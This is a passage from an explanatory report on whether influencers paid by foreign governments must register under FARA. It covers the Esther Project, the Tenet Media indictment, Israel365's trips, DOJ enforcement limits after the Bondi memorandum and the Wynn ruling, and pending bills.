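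The Quincy Institute puts Davis's total pay from Israel at $161,500, which should not be read as the price of his posts because he was also hired to manage other influencers. Under his second contract, which he also filed with the U.S. Department of Justice (2025), he worked for LDRS Group, the Tel Aviv influencer marketing firm, from 25 February 2024. He was to manage up to ten influencers for $10,000 a month, plus 15 percent of the cost of their contracts. The two contracts do not show how much of $153,500 of the total was for this work and how much, if any, was for posts on Jews of NY.

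They do not list any posts either. The Quincy Institute reviewed Jews of NY's posts from the second half of January 2024 and found several videos calling on Hamas to release the hostages, which fits Davis's description of the campaign. Another video, from 27 January, showed a different influencer at the United Nations complaining that the world had been brainwashed about who was committing genocide. A viewer could not tell whether Israel had paid for any of these videos. A list of the paid posts may exist, because Havas's order required Davis to report "placement and performance figures" separately on his invoice.

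That list is not in his public file. As of August 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice listed six documents for Davis Media NY, all from the day it registered. The file contained no copies of posts and no supplemental statement, although the firm's first six-month period would have ended in April.

The LDRS contract also bears on the dispute over how many posts the Esther Project expected. Davis had to ensure that the "contracted talent" delivered or shared five pieces of content a week. It is not entirely clear whether that meant five each or five in total. But five among ten people would be one post per person every two weeks, which seems too little to justify paying a manager $10,000 a month. Five each would be about 22 a month, not far below the 25 to 30 that JTA understood each Esther Project influencer to owe. This modestly supports JTA's reading, and therefore a price well below $7,000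 a post, though a different intermediary drew up the LDRS contract more than a year earlier.

The contract does not name the ten influencers, and it makes information about them confidential. The only short forms in the file are two from Davis himself. If he recruited anyone, those people, like the Bridges Partners cohort, have a registered manager but no registrations of their own. Davis's filing shows that someone who posts for a living can register, even very late, but it is a weaker precedent for the influencers a manager hires.

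### Tenet Media's commentators, whom prosecutors treated as deceived

On 4 September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT. *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024) charges the pair with conspiracy to violate FARA and conspiracy to launder money, and alleges that they secretly funded and directed a video company in Tennessee. No court has tested the allegations. *Russian Funding of US and Canadian Political Influencers* (Bridgman, Abrahams and colleagues, 2024) identifies the company as Tenet Media and lists six commentators who joined it, including Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson.

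According to *Two RT Employees Indicted For Covertly Funding And Directing U.S. Company*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, RT wired Tenet about $9.7 million through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius between October 2023 and August 2024. That was nearly 90 percent of the deposits into Tenet's bank account. The wires often carried notes about buying electronics, and one payment of $318,800 was supposedly for iPhones. About $8.7 million allegedly went on to three of the commentators, according to The Daily Muck's *Alleged RT Agents Charged With Deceiving American Public*.

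One of Tenet's two founders worked as a talent scout to recruit the commentators. The proposed terms were $8,000 a month plus a percentage of any deals with influencers, much like Davis's terms with LDRS. Agents are often paid this way, but the fees the commentators asked for were unusually high. One wanted close to $5 million a year, and another wanted $100,000 for each weekly episode. The founder warned that it would be hard to cover such fees from advertising and sponsors, but the investor's representatives wanted to go ahead.

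The investor, "Eduard Grigoriann", did not exist. When one commentator asked for information about him, the founder passed on a one-page profile describing him as a banker who had worked in Brussels and France. The commentator then signed up and made about 130 videos.

Prosecutors gave no explicit reason in the indictment for leaving out the commentators, but they probably did so because failing to register is a crime only if it is wilful. They describe the deception of two commentators as part of the scheme, and it would be hard to prove that someone who believed a private investor was paying had wilfully concealed work for Russia. Johnson said he was a victim and that his lawyers had negotiated a "standard, arms-length deal", according to Seana Davis of Logically Facts, a fact-checking site. Another commentator said he had kept full editorial control.

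Still, FARA covers work for foreign individuals as well as governments, and Grigoriann was supposed to be a European banker. The commentator who read his profile therefore had some reason to think the money came from abroad. Prosecutors evidently did not think that was enough to charge him, though he might have had other defences, such as that he was only licensing his own show.

Control over content played a larger part in this case than in what is known about the Esther Project. Prosecutors allege that Afanasyeva, using false names, posted or directed the posting of hundreds of videos. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, she suggested that Tenet focus on "the Ukraine/U.S. angle". Courthouse News reported that a founder replied the next day that one of the commentators would be "happy to cover it". If that commentator had known who was asking, the exchange would have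 been strong evidence of agency, because the request was specific and the commentator was being paid.

The commentators didn't need instructions to produce much of their output. Bridgman and colleagues concluded that Russia had found people who already held pro-Russian or divisive views and given them more money. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Battle for the American Mind* (2026) made a similar point about the commentators' usual material. Although the commentators were sincere, the government treated the videos as covert foreign influence and brought its case against the people who supplied the money.

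The lack of charges against the founders, Lauren Chen and Liam Donovan, is harder to explain. Both allegedly knew where the money came from, and neither had registered, yet prosecutors had not charged either of them by June 2026. Several former federal prosecutors told Columbia Journalism Review that this was strange, and a few speculated that the evidence might have been too weak. The magazine's writer doubted that the couple could have been unaware of the money's source, because they had referred in private messages to being paid by "the Russians". But the indictment's examples of these messages are from 2021 and January 2022, when the founders openly worked for RT and its affiliates. On their own, the messages do not prove that the founders later knew who was behind Grigoriann.

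That earlier work is a closer match for the Esther Project than Tenet itself, because an influencer knowingly took a foreign state broadcaster's money and posted under their own name with no label. Between March 2021 and February 2022, one founder billed RT's parent organisation for about 217 videos and published about 209 of them on personal YouTube channels without mentioning RT. Prosecutors described this as background and did not charge the founder for it. The reason may have been jurisdictional, since the founder worked through a Canadian company and it is unclear how much of the work took place in the United States.

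Columbia Journalism Review described the case in June 2026 as open but stalled. The two Russians were still out of reach, and UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that prosecutors had announced no new charges. Chen denies the allegations and says the videos came from the creators' "sincerely held beliefs". She and Donovan left the United States after losing their right to work there. They returned in December 2025, and Chen publicly thanked the Trump administration for its help. The only penalties so far have come from outside the courts, such as YouTube's removal of Tenet's channel and four others connected with Chen.

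### Israel365's guests received travel

In August 2025, 15 influencers from Trump's MAGA movement toured Israel with the advocacy group Israel365. The Foreign Ministry had awarded the group a no-bid contract worth $70,000 according to Axios' *Israel courts MAGA influencers amid Gaza backlash* (2025), $86,000 according to Jewish Insider's *A trip to Israel becomes a wake-up call for MAGA influencers* (2025), and $93,000 for a planned 16 people according to the Quincy Institute. Changes in the exchange rate may explain part of the difference. The contract came to between $4,700 and $5,800 a guest, and the ministry was not the only funder.

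Israel365 covered hotels, transport, meals, activities and armed guards. Xaviaer DuRousseau, one of the guests, told WIRED in *Right-Wing Influencers Are Turning to Foreign Affairs* that his travel and accommodation were largely paid for, but that he did not have to make content. Jayne Zirkle, another guest, told the magazine that nobody had paid her to make content. They almost certainly knew of the ministry's role, since news of its contract had come out in July.

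The trip seems to have changed at least one mind. Lance Johnston told Jewish Insider that he "used to be pretty anti-Israel before the trip" and had opposed sending it a lot of money for its wars. After meeting Israeli soldiers at a barbecue, he said, "I'm fine with sending them weapons." Rabbi Pesach Wolicki, who organised the trip, said he kept hearing guests conclude that the media had lied to them about Israel. Wolicki had an interest in the trip's success. Both men spoke within weeks of it, so their comments don't show how long the effect lasted.

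An influencer who went on an earlier sponsored trip told the Quincy Institute about meeting relatives of people whom Hamas had killed, saying, "It kind of radicalizes you". The influencer then lost 15,000 Instagram followers for posting about the trip. According to Wolicki, Zirkle lost her job at Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast for going with Israel365.

FARA has no general exception for benefits in kind. The form that Davis completed covers money or any other "thing of value" from the foreign principal, which would include a hotel room. If the ministry had offered a week in Jerusalem in exchange for five agreed videos, the trip would have been compensation for the videos.

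There is no evidence of such a bargain. The ministry plainly hoped its guests would post, and several did, but hoping for posts does not amount to requesting a particular course of conduct. On the known facts, the guests resemble the congressman who visits Turkey in Heymann's example, and they probably did not have to register.

Israel365's position is more awkward because it accepted a ministry contract to do a specific job. In the memo Axios obtained, officials called Israel365 "uniquely suited" to help MAGA groups reach religious and ideological audiences in both countries. Whether it had to register under FARA would depend partly on how much of the work took place in the United States. At Turning Point USA's America Fest conference, Wolicki met the people who recruited the influencers. The accounts of the trip do not mention a FARA registration.

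Other visits came with tighter conditions and no fee. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Israel's Influencer Insiders* (2025), the commentator Eitan Fischberger describes visiting the Gaza border at the Israeli army's invitation. A spokesman told him the army would have to clear anything he posted, in case he had filmed something sensitive. Fischberger said he was unpaid and had lost money on petrol. A security check lets an army block footage, but not dictate what a visitor argues. The check would be stronger evidence of agency if the army had used it to change his message, but Fischberger does not say it did.

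A broad reading of FARA would affect far more people than these few. JNS's *Israel to combat media bias via flurry of international delegations* (2025) reported that the ministry planned to host 400 delegations with more than 5,000 participants that year, compared with 25 delegations in an average year. If a free trip and a favourable post were enough to make someone an agent, many of the American pastors, journalists and officials among the participants would have to register.

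### The cases compared

The work an influencer agreed to do matters more than whether the reward was cash or travel. If the Esther Project's influencers were paid for a set number of posts, as planned, their position would be much closer to that of the people Davis was supposed to manage than to that of Israel365's guests. Whether they knew the source of the money would then affect their risk of prosecution. Tenet's commentators could point to a fake investor as the reason they didn't know, but anyone who worked for Bridges Partners after its filing became public would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

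The members of Parscale's reported network may have had more direction, since Time's sources described suggested wording in private chats. Clock Tower X also makes open appeals, such as an April email, *This is how we keep America safe* (2026), which asked readers to share an advertisement with their friends and included a label naming the State of Israel. A paid member of a private chat might become an agent, but a reader who forwarded the advertisement would not become one merely by answering a general appeal.

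| Case | Money or travel | Control over content | Knew the source? | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoav Davis | $161,500 in total, including $8,000 for work in January 2024 | Unknown for his own posts | Yes | Registered nearly 21 months after starting; paid posts not identified |
| Influencers Davis was to manage | Unknown, as is whether any joined | Five pieces a week, to agreed standards | Unknown | Names unknown; no short forms in his file |
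| Tenet commentators | About $8.7 million to three of them, allegedly | At least one alleged request through a founder; some say they had full control | No, according to prosecutors | Tenet never registered |
| Israel365 guests | Travel and accommodation; two deny being paid or required to post | No known requirements | Almost certainly | Press reports; no known registrations |
| Esther Project cohort | Budget of up to $900,000; individual pay unknown | Planned number of posts; any scripts unknown | Unknown | Firm registered; no influencer had by mid-2026 |
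| Parscale's reported network | Pay based on engagement, according to Time's sources; amounts unknown | Suggested wording, according to the same sources | Unknown | Clock Tower X registered; no known short form from an influencer |

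## What the Justice Department can do, and what it has done

The Justice Department can write to a suspected foreign agent, tell a registrant to correct its filings, file a civil suit, or bring criminal charges. It has not publicly taken any of these steps over the Esther Project. The campaign was probably too short for a civil suit, and Department policy has discouraged criminal charges since February 2025.

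### From a letter to a prosecution

The FARA Unit, which runs the register, usually starts with a letter of inquiry. According to the Department of Justice, it sends one when it has "credible indications" that someone may have to register, and the letter may ask for more information. The law firm King & Spalding describes the aim as voluntary compliance. Many recipients turn out not to need to register. The National Law Review attributes this partly to the unit's reliance on press reports, which can be incomplete or wrong. In this case, no press report named a member of the Bridges Partners cohort, so the unit would have had to start with the firm.

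An influencer unsure whether to register could have asked the unit for an advisory opinion, which costs $96 and is available to any party to a planned arrangement. The unit aims to reply within 30 days, but a new agent has only ten days to register, so an influencer would have had to ask before agreeing to take part. It is too late to ask about posts from 2025 because the unit does not give opinions on conduct that is entirely in the past.

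If a firm has already registered, the unit can send it a deficiency notice listing what is wrong with its filings. Ten days after receiving the notice, the firm may no longer act as a foreign agent unless it has filed a full correction, according to the Department of Justice's *FARA Enforcement*. King & Spalding notes that the Department treats these notices as optional, although the statute uses the word "shall." A notice would have been appropriate for Bridges Partners if its filings should have named the influencers. The unit could not have sent one to the influencers because they had filed nothing to correct.

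The Department can also ask a federal court to make someone register, correct a filing or stop acting as an agent. Skadden's *Attorney General Announces Shift in Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement Priorities* (2025) points out that FARA has no civil fines. An agent who loses a civil case therefore has to disclose the work but pays no penalty for hiding it.

The Department may send many letters before it sues. In a 2023 case that Caplin & Drysdale summarises, a Pennsylvania consultancy left its bylaws out of its registration and then filed no supplemental statements. The Department sent several letters, a deficiency notice and a notice of non-compliance, and sued only when it got no substantive reply. Other suits begin with an inspection of a registrant's books, according to the Department's archived *Criminal Resource Manual 2062 Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement*. A few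 have followed when someone refused to answer the unit's questions or answered falsely.

Criminal penalties are much heavier. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. FARA itself sets the maximum fine at $10,000, according to the Department of Justice's outline of the statute, but a general sentencing law raises it. Failing to label material properly carries at most six months in prison and a $5,000 fine, so an influencer who neither registered nor labelled a post would risk a much heavier penalty for not registering. Someone who registers late can still be prosecuted for an earlier wilful failure to register.

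### Proving that an influencer acted wilfully

An influencer commits a crime under the Act only by breaking it wilfully. That means being aware that the law specifically prohibits what they are doing, according to the law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026). Intending to post for money is not enough, so a prosecutor would have to show what the influencer knew about both the client and the law.

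The chain of payments through Havas and Bridges Partners makes it harder to prove that an influencer knew who the client was. Each contract needs to name only the two parties signing it, so an influencer might have seen only the name of an American company. Even someone who had heard that Havas was involved would have learned only that a large advertising group had a client. Prosecutors accepted this kind of ignorance in the Tenet Media case, saying that the commentators had worked unknowingly for a Russian front (Fortune, 2024).

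Whether the influencers knew about the law is a separate problem. Bridges Partners must have known about FARA by the time it registered, but that does not show what it told the people it recruited. Its budget included money for legal compliance. If its lawyers warned the influencers that they might have to register, those who ignored the warning would struggle to claim that they did not know about the law. But if the lawyers told them that the firm's own registration was enough, the influencers would have a good defence even if the advice was wrong.

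The government's best evidence would probably come from posts made after the press reports of 30 September 2025. If the firm ended the campaign in November as planned, a criminal case would depend largely on one month of posts.

### The Bondi memorandum

Attorney General Pam Bondi made such a case less likely on her first day in office, 5 February 2025. She limited criminal FARA charges to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors" in a memorandum quoted by FARA.us (2025), a legal information site. She also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told the FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance.

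King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) distinguishes espionage, which takes information out of the country, from influence operations, which put information into it, and says that Bondi, read literally, may have ruled out charges over influence operations altogether. Paying Americans to post about Israel would be an influence operation. The Esther Project would be especially hard to call espionage because the firm running it had filed its budget with the Justice Department.

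Prosecutors soon cited the memorandum when they asked a Texas court to dismiss foreign-agent charges against Henry Cuellar, a Democratic congressman accused of taking bribes from Azerbaijan's government. The charges came under a companion law for public officials, and the court dismissed them on 19 August 2025, when the Esther Project was supposed to be in its second month of posting. Saul Ewing found that the Department began no significant FARA prosecutions in 2025.

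Older cases continued, however. The trial of Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors accused of acting for China, ended with a hung jury in December 2025, and jury selection for a retrial is due in January 2027. A jury has also convicted the former congressman David Rivera of FARA violations, according to a headline on FARA.us. Cohen, Petersen and Burbage describe the Department's approach as increasingly aggressive in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*. Lawyers who sell compliance advice have some reason to stress the risk, but these cases show that the law is still in use.

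President Trump's order of September 2025 on political violence also revived FARA enforcement for one purpose, but pro-Israel posts are an unlikely target.

The memorandum is a policy and does not change what FARA requires. FARA.us pointed out that the administration could withdraw it or bring charges in a particular case anyway. Bondi has since left office, and Todd Blanche became attorney general in the summer of 2026. An influencer who relies on the memorandum could therefore still be charged if the Department changes its position before the time limit for charges runs out.

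### Why *Wynn* matters for a campaign that has ended

Bondi wanted the FARA Unit to concentrate on civil enforcement, but the federal appeals court in Washington had already ruled that the government cannot sue to make someone register after they have stopped working as a foreign agent. The case concerned Stephen Wynn, a casino owner. The government alleged that in 2017, at the request of a Chinese security official, he lobbied President Trump and his officials to remove a Chinese businessperson from the United States. Wynn stopped lobbying that October. In May 2018 the Department advised him to register. It exchanged letters with him for four years and sued in 2022.

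In *Attorney General of the United States v. Stephen Wynn*, Millett (2024), writing for the court, upheld the dismissal of the suit. She relied on *United States v. McGoff*, a 1987 decision of the same court, which held that the duty to register expires when an agent stops acting for the foreign principal. She also relied on FARA's section on civil suits, which lets the government sue an agent who "fails to comply". The government argued that this covered past violations, but Millett answered that Congress had used the present tense. A court can order someone to stop acting as an agent or to meet a current duty, but Wynn had stopped years earlier and had no current duty.

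In December 2024, the full court declined to rehear the case. The ruling binds only the federal courts in Washington, though Saul Ewing expects it to influence judges elsewhere.

Short campaigns benefit most from this ruling. The Esther Project was due to end about nine weeks after Bridges Partners registered. In that time the FARA Unit would have had to learn the influencers' names, write to them, consider their answers and take a case to court. In Wynn's case, four years passed between the first letter and the lawsuit. If the influencers stopped posting in October, as the plan implies, their duty to register may have expired before anyone complained.

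So if the campaign ended on schedule, a civil suit to make its influencers register would fail in Washington. The government could sue an influencer who lives elsewhere and hope that another appeals court would disagree with Millett. It could also sue anyone from the campaign who is now working on another Israeli contract without registering. Starboard's "persuasion pilot", for example, is due to last 120 days. Shaw reports that the firm signed the contract on 13 October 2026, so the work could run until about 10 February 2027, but he gives no evidence that the firm has hired influencers.

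Prosecution is still possible for past work, and is the only remedy left for it, according to King & Spalding's *Attorney General of the United States v. Wynn* (2024). Under *McGoff*, the usual five-year limit starts when the agent stops, even though failure to register is a continuing offence under FARA. For someone who last posted in October 2025, the limit would expire in October 2030, more than a year and a half after the next president takes office. But while Bondi's policy lasts, an influencer who stopped in 2025 has little to fear from a civil suit or a prosecution.

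Bridges Partners is in a different position because it registered. To end its registration, a registrant must file a final statement within 30 days of finishing the work. If the firm closed its registration in November 2025, officials could still inspect its books until November 2028 under the three-year rule on records.

It is less clear what would happen if the firm refused. King & Spalding reads *Wynn* as barring civil suits over other past obligations as well as registration. But the duty to keep records continues after the work ends, so a firm that withheld them today would arguably be breaking the law today. The court in *Wynn* did not decide that question. An inspection is probably the Department's most practical way to learn the influencers' names, because the Department would not first have to prove that any of them was a foreign agent.

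### What the complaint asked for

The Quincy Institute and Public Citizen sent their complaint to John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, on 12 November 2025, with at most 18 days of the planned campaign left. They accused 14 to 18 influencers of breaking the law. But in the version Public Citizen published, they asked only that the Department make Bridges Partners amend its filings to disclose the "complete names, addresses, and contracts" of every influencer paid to work for Israel's Foreign Ministry.

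In the complaint, the groups argue that the influencers should have registered, but they do not ask the Department to make them register, to prosecute anyone or to inspect the firm's books. The headline on Cleveland-Stout's article about the complaint went further, saying that the groups were demanding that the influencers register.

This was a sensible choice, because the groups did not know whom to accuse and the Department could have acted on their request by sending a deficiency notice to a single firm. But they made the request late. Even if the Department had sent a notice the same day, the ten days would not have run out until 22 November. The firm could not lawfully have continued the campaign after that without correcting its filings, but by then it had only about a week of work left.

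Even full disclosure by Bridges Partners would not have covered other contracts. Cleveland-Stout mentions Genesis 21 Consulting, which Israel hired in August 2025 for work that included "influencer outreach". He also quotes a plan by Show Faith by Works to find influencers "to hire in exchange for favorable coverage". The Foreign Ministry told Haaretz that claims of an agreement with that group involving payments to influencers were false.

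There is no known public response to the complaint. The Department may still have acted, because the FARA Unit keeps investigations confidential and does not update even the people who complained. An amended filing that named the influencers would be a clear sign of success, but none has been found.

### The rumoured inquiry of spring 2026

During the war with Iran, conservative influencers began accusing one another of being targets of a Justice Department investigation. The supposed investigation was into whether foreign sources had paid commentators to argue for or against the war, so it was not specifically about Israel. The Bulwark's *MAGA Influencers Are Salivating Over Jailing Each Other* called the rumours unsubstantiated.

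Will Sommer, who wrote that report, traced the story to a post by an account called "Zero Hour", whose owner he described as a "shady character". According to AlterNet's *MAGA influencers are eating their own with a new conspiracy theory*, he doubted that the investigation existed, and the Department had neither confirmed nor denied it. Another AlterNet article found no evidence of it beyond social media. Raw Story also considered an inquiry unlikely and noted that Bondi had scaled back FARA enforcement.

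Although several influencers welcomed the idea of an investigation because they expected it to put their rivals in jail, their excitement is not evidence that one exists. Vice President Vance made a much more serious accusation that July, but the reports on it do not mention a Justice Department inquiry either. Until a better source appears, the investigation should be treated as a rumour.

### New rules and bills

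The Department has been trying to rewrite its FARA regulations since 2021. It published a proposal on 2 January 2025, having promised in its announcement to update the labelling rules (Department of Justice, 2024). In September 2025 the Department withdrew more than fifty other regulatory actions but kept this one.

In August 2026 the Justice Department said it was considering a final rule that would adopt "many, but not all" of its proposed changes to the FARA regulations, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). FARA.us' *Final Rules (Finally)?* (2026) noted that the Department had not said when it would decide whether to adopt a rule.

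The most useful change for influencers would be clearer instructions on labelling digital media. The Department also expects to broaden exemptions for corporations and law firms, which is unlikely to help someone whose work serves a foreign government. A new regulation could not easily undo *Wynn*, because the court based that decision on the statute.

Congress could undo this by passing the Foreign Agents Transparency Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would let the attorney general order people to register after their work had ended. As of May 2026, Saul Ewing listed it as still in committee. Even if it passed, lawyers would probably argue over whether it covered work finished before it became law.

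A House bill deals with influencers directly. Rep. Anna Paulina Luna (2026), a Florida Republican, announced the Foreign Propaganda Disclosure Act on 24 August with another Republican and two Democrats. It would add social media influencers to FARA's definition of a publicity agent and define an influencer as anyone with a monetised account. Jewish Insider's *Bipartisan group introduces bill to make influencers register under FARA* (2026) linked the bill to suspicion among conservatives of Israeli, Qatari, Turkish and Ukrainian influence online. The bill was before the House Judiciary Committee by late August, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10166* (2026).

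The bill might change less than its title suggests, because FARA's definition of a publicity agent is already broad enough to cover many paid posts. The influencers' better arguments are that nobody has shown they acted at Israel's request or knew who was paying, and the sponsors' summary of the bill does not address either point. Their lawyers could cite the bill as a sign that the present law is unclear. The bill's own definition could also miss people who take a fee for a single post but whose accounts do not count as monetised.

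Two other bills have similar names. The PAID OFF Act, led by Sen. John Cornyn, would restrict FARA exemptions for agents of countries of concern such as China and Russia. It has cleared the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, but it would not affect Israel's contractors unless the government added Israel to the list of those countries. The PAID Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) introduced in July, would require a disclaimer when a political committee or candidate pays for a post. Craig Holman of Public Citizen mentioned foreign governments when he endorsed it, but Israel's Foreign Ministry is neither a political committee nor a candidate.

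All these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### Sponsorship rules

The Federal Trade Commission expects influencers to disclose when a company pays them to endorse a product. Its rules cover commercial advertising, so they probably do not apply to a paid post defending Israel's conduct in Gaza. Net Influencer's *California Lawmakers Introduce Bill Requiring Influencers to Disclose Paid Political Posts* explains another gap, in campaign finance law, that the PAID Act is meant to close.

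Platform rules can be stricter than FARA. Instagram and YouTube have tools for labelling paid partnerships, and TikTok has for years prohibited paid political content, including posts that creators make for a fee. If TikTok applied that policy to the Esther Project, the posts would have been prohibited even with a FARA label. But a platform has to find out about a payment before it can act, and it can only remove posts or accounts, not make Bridges Partners disclose whom it paid.
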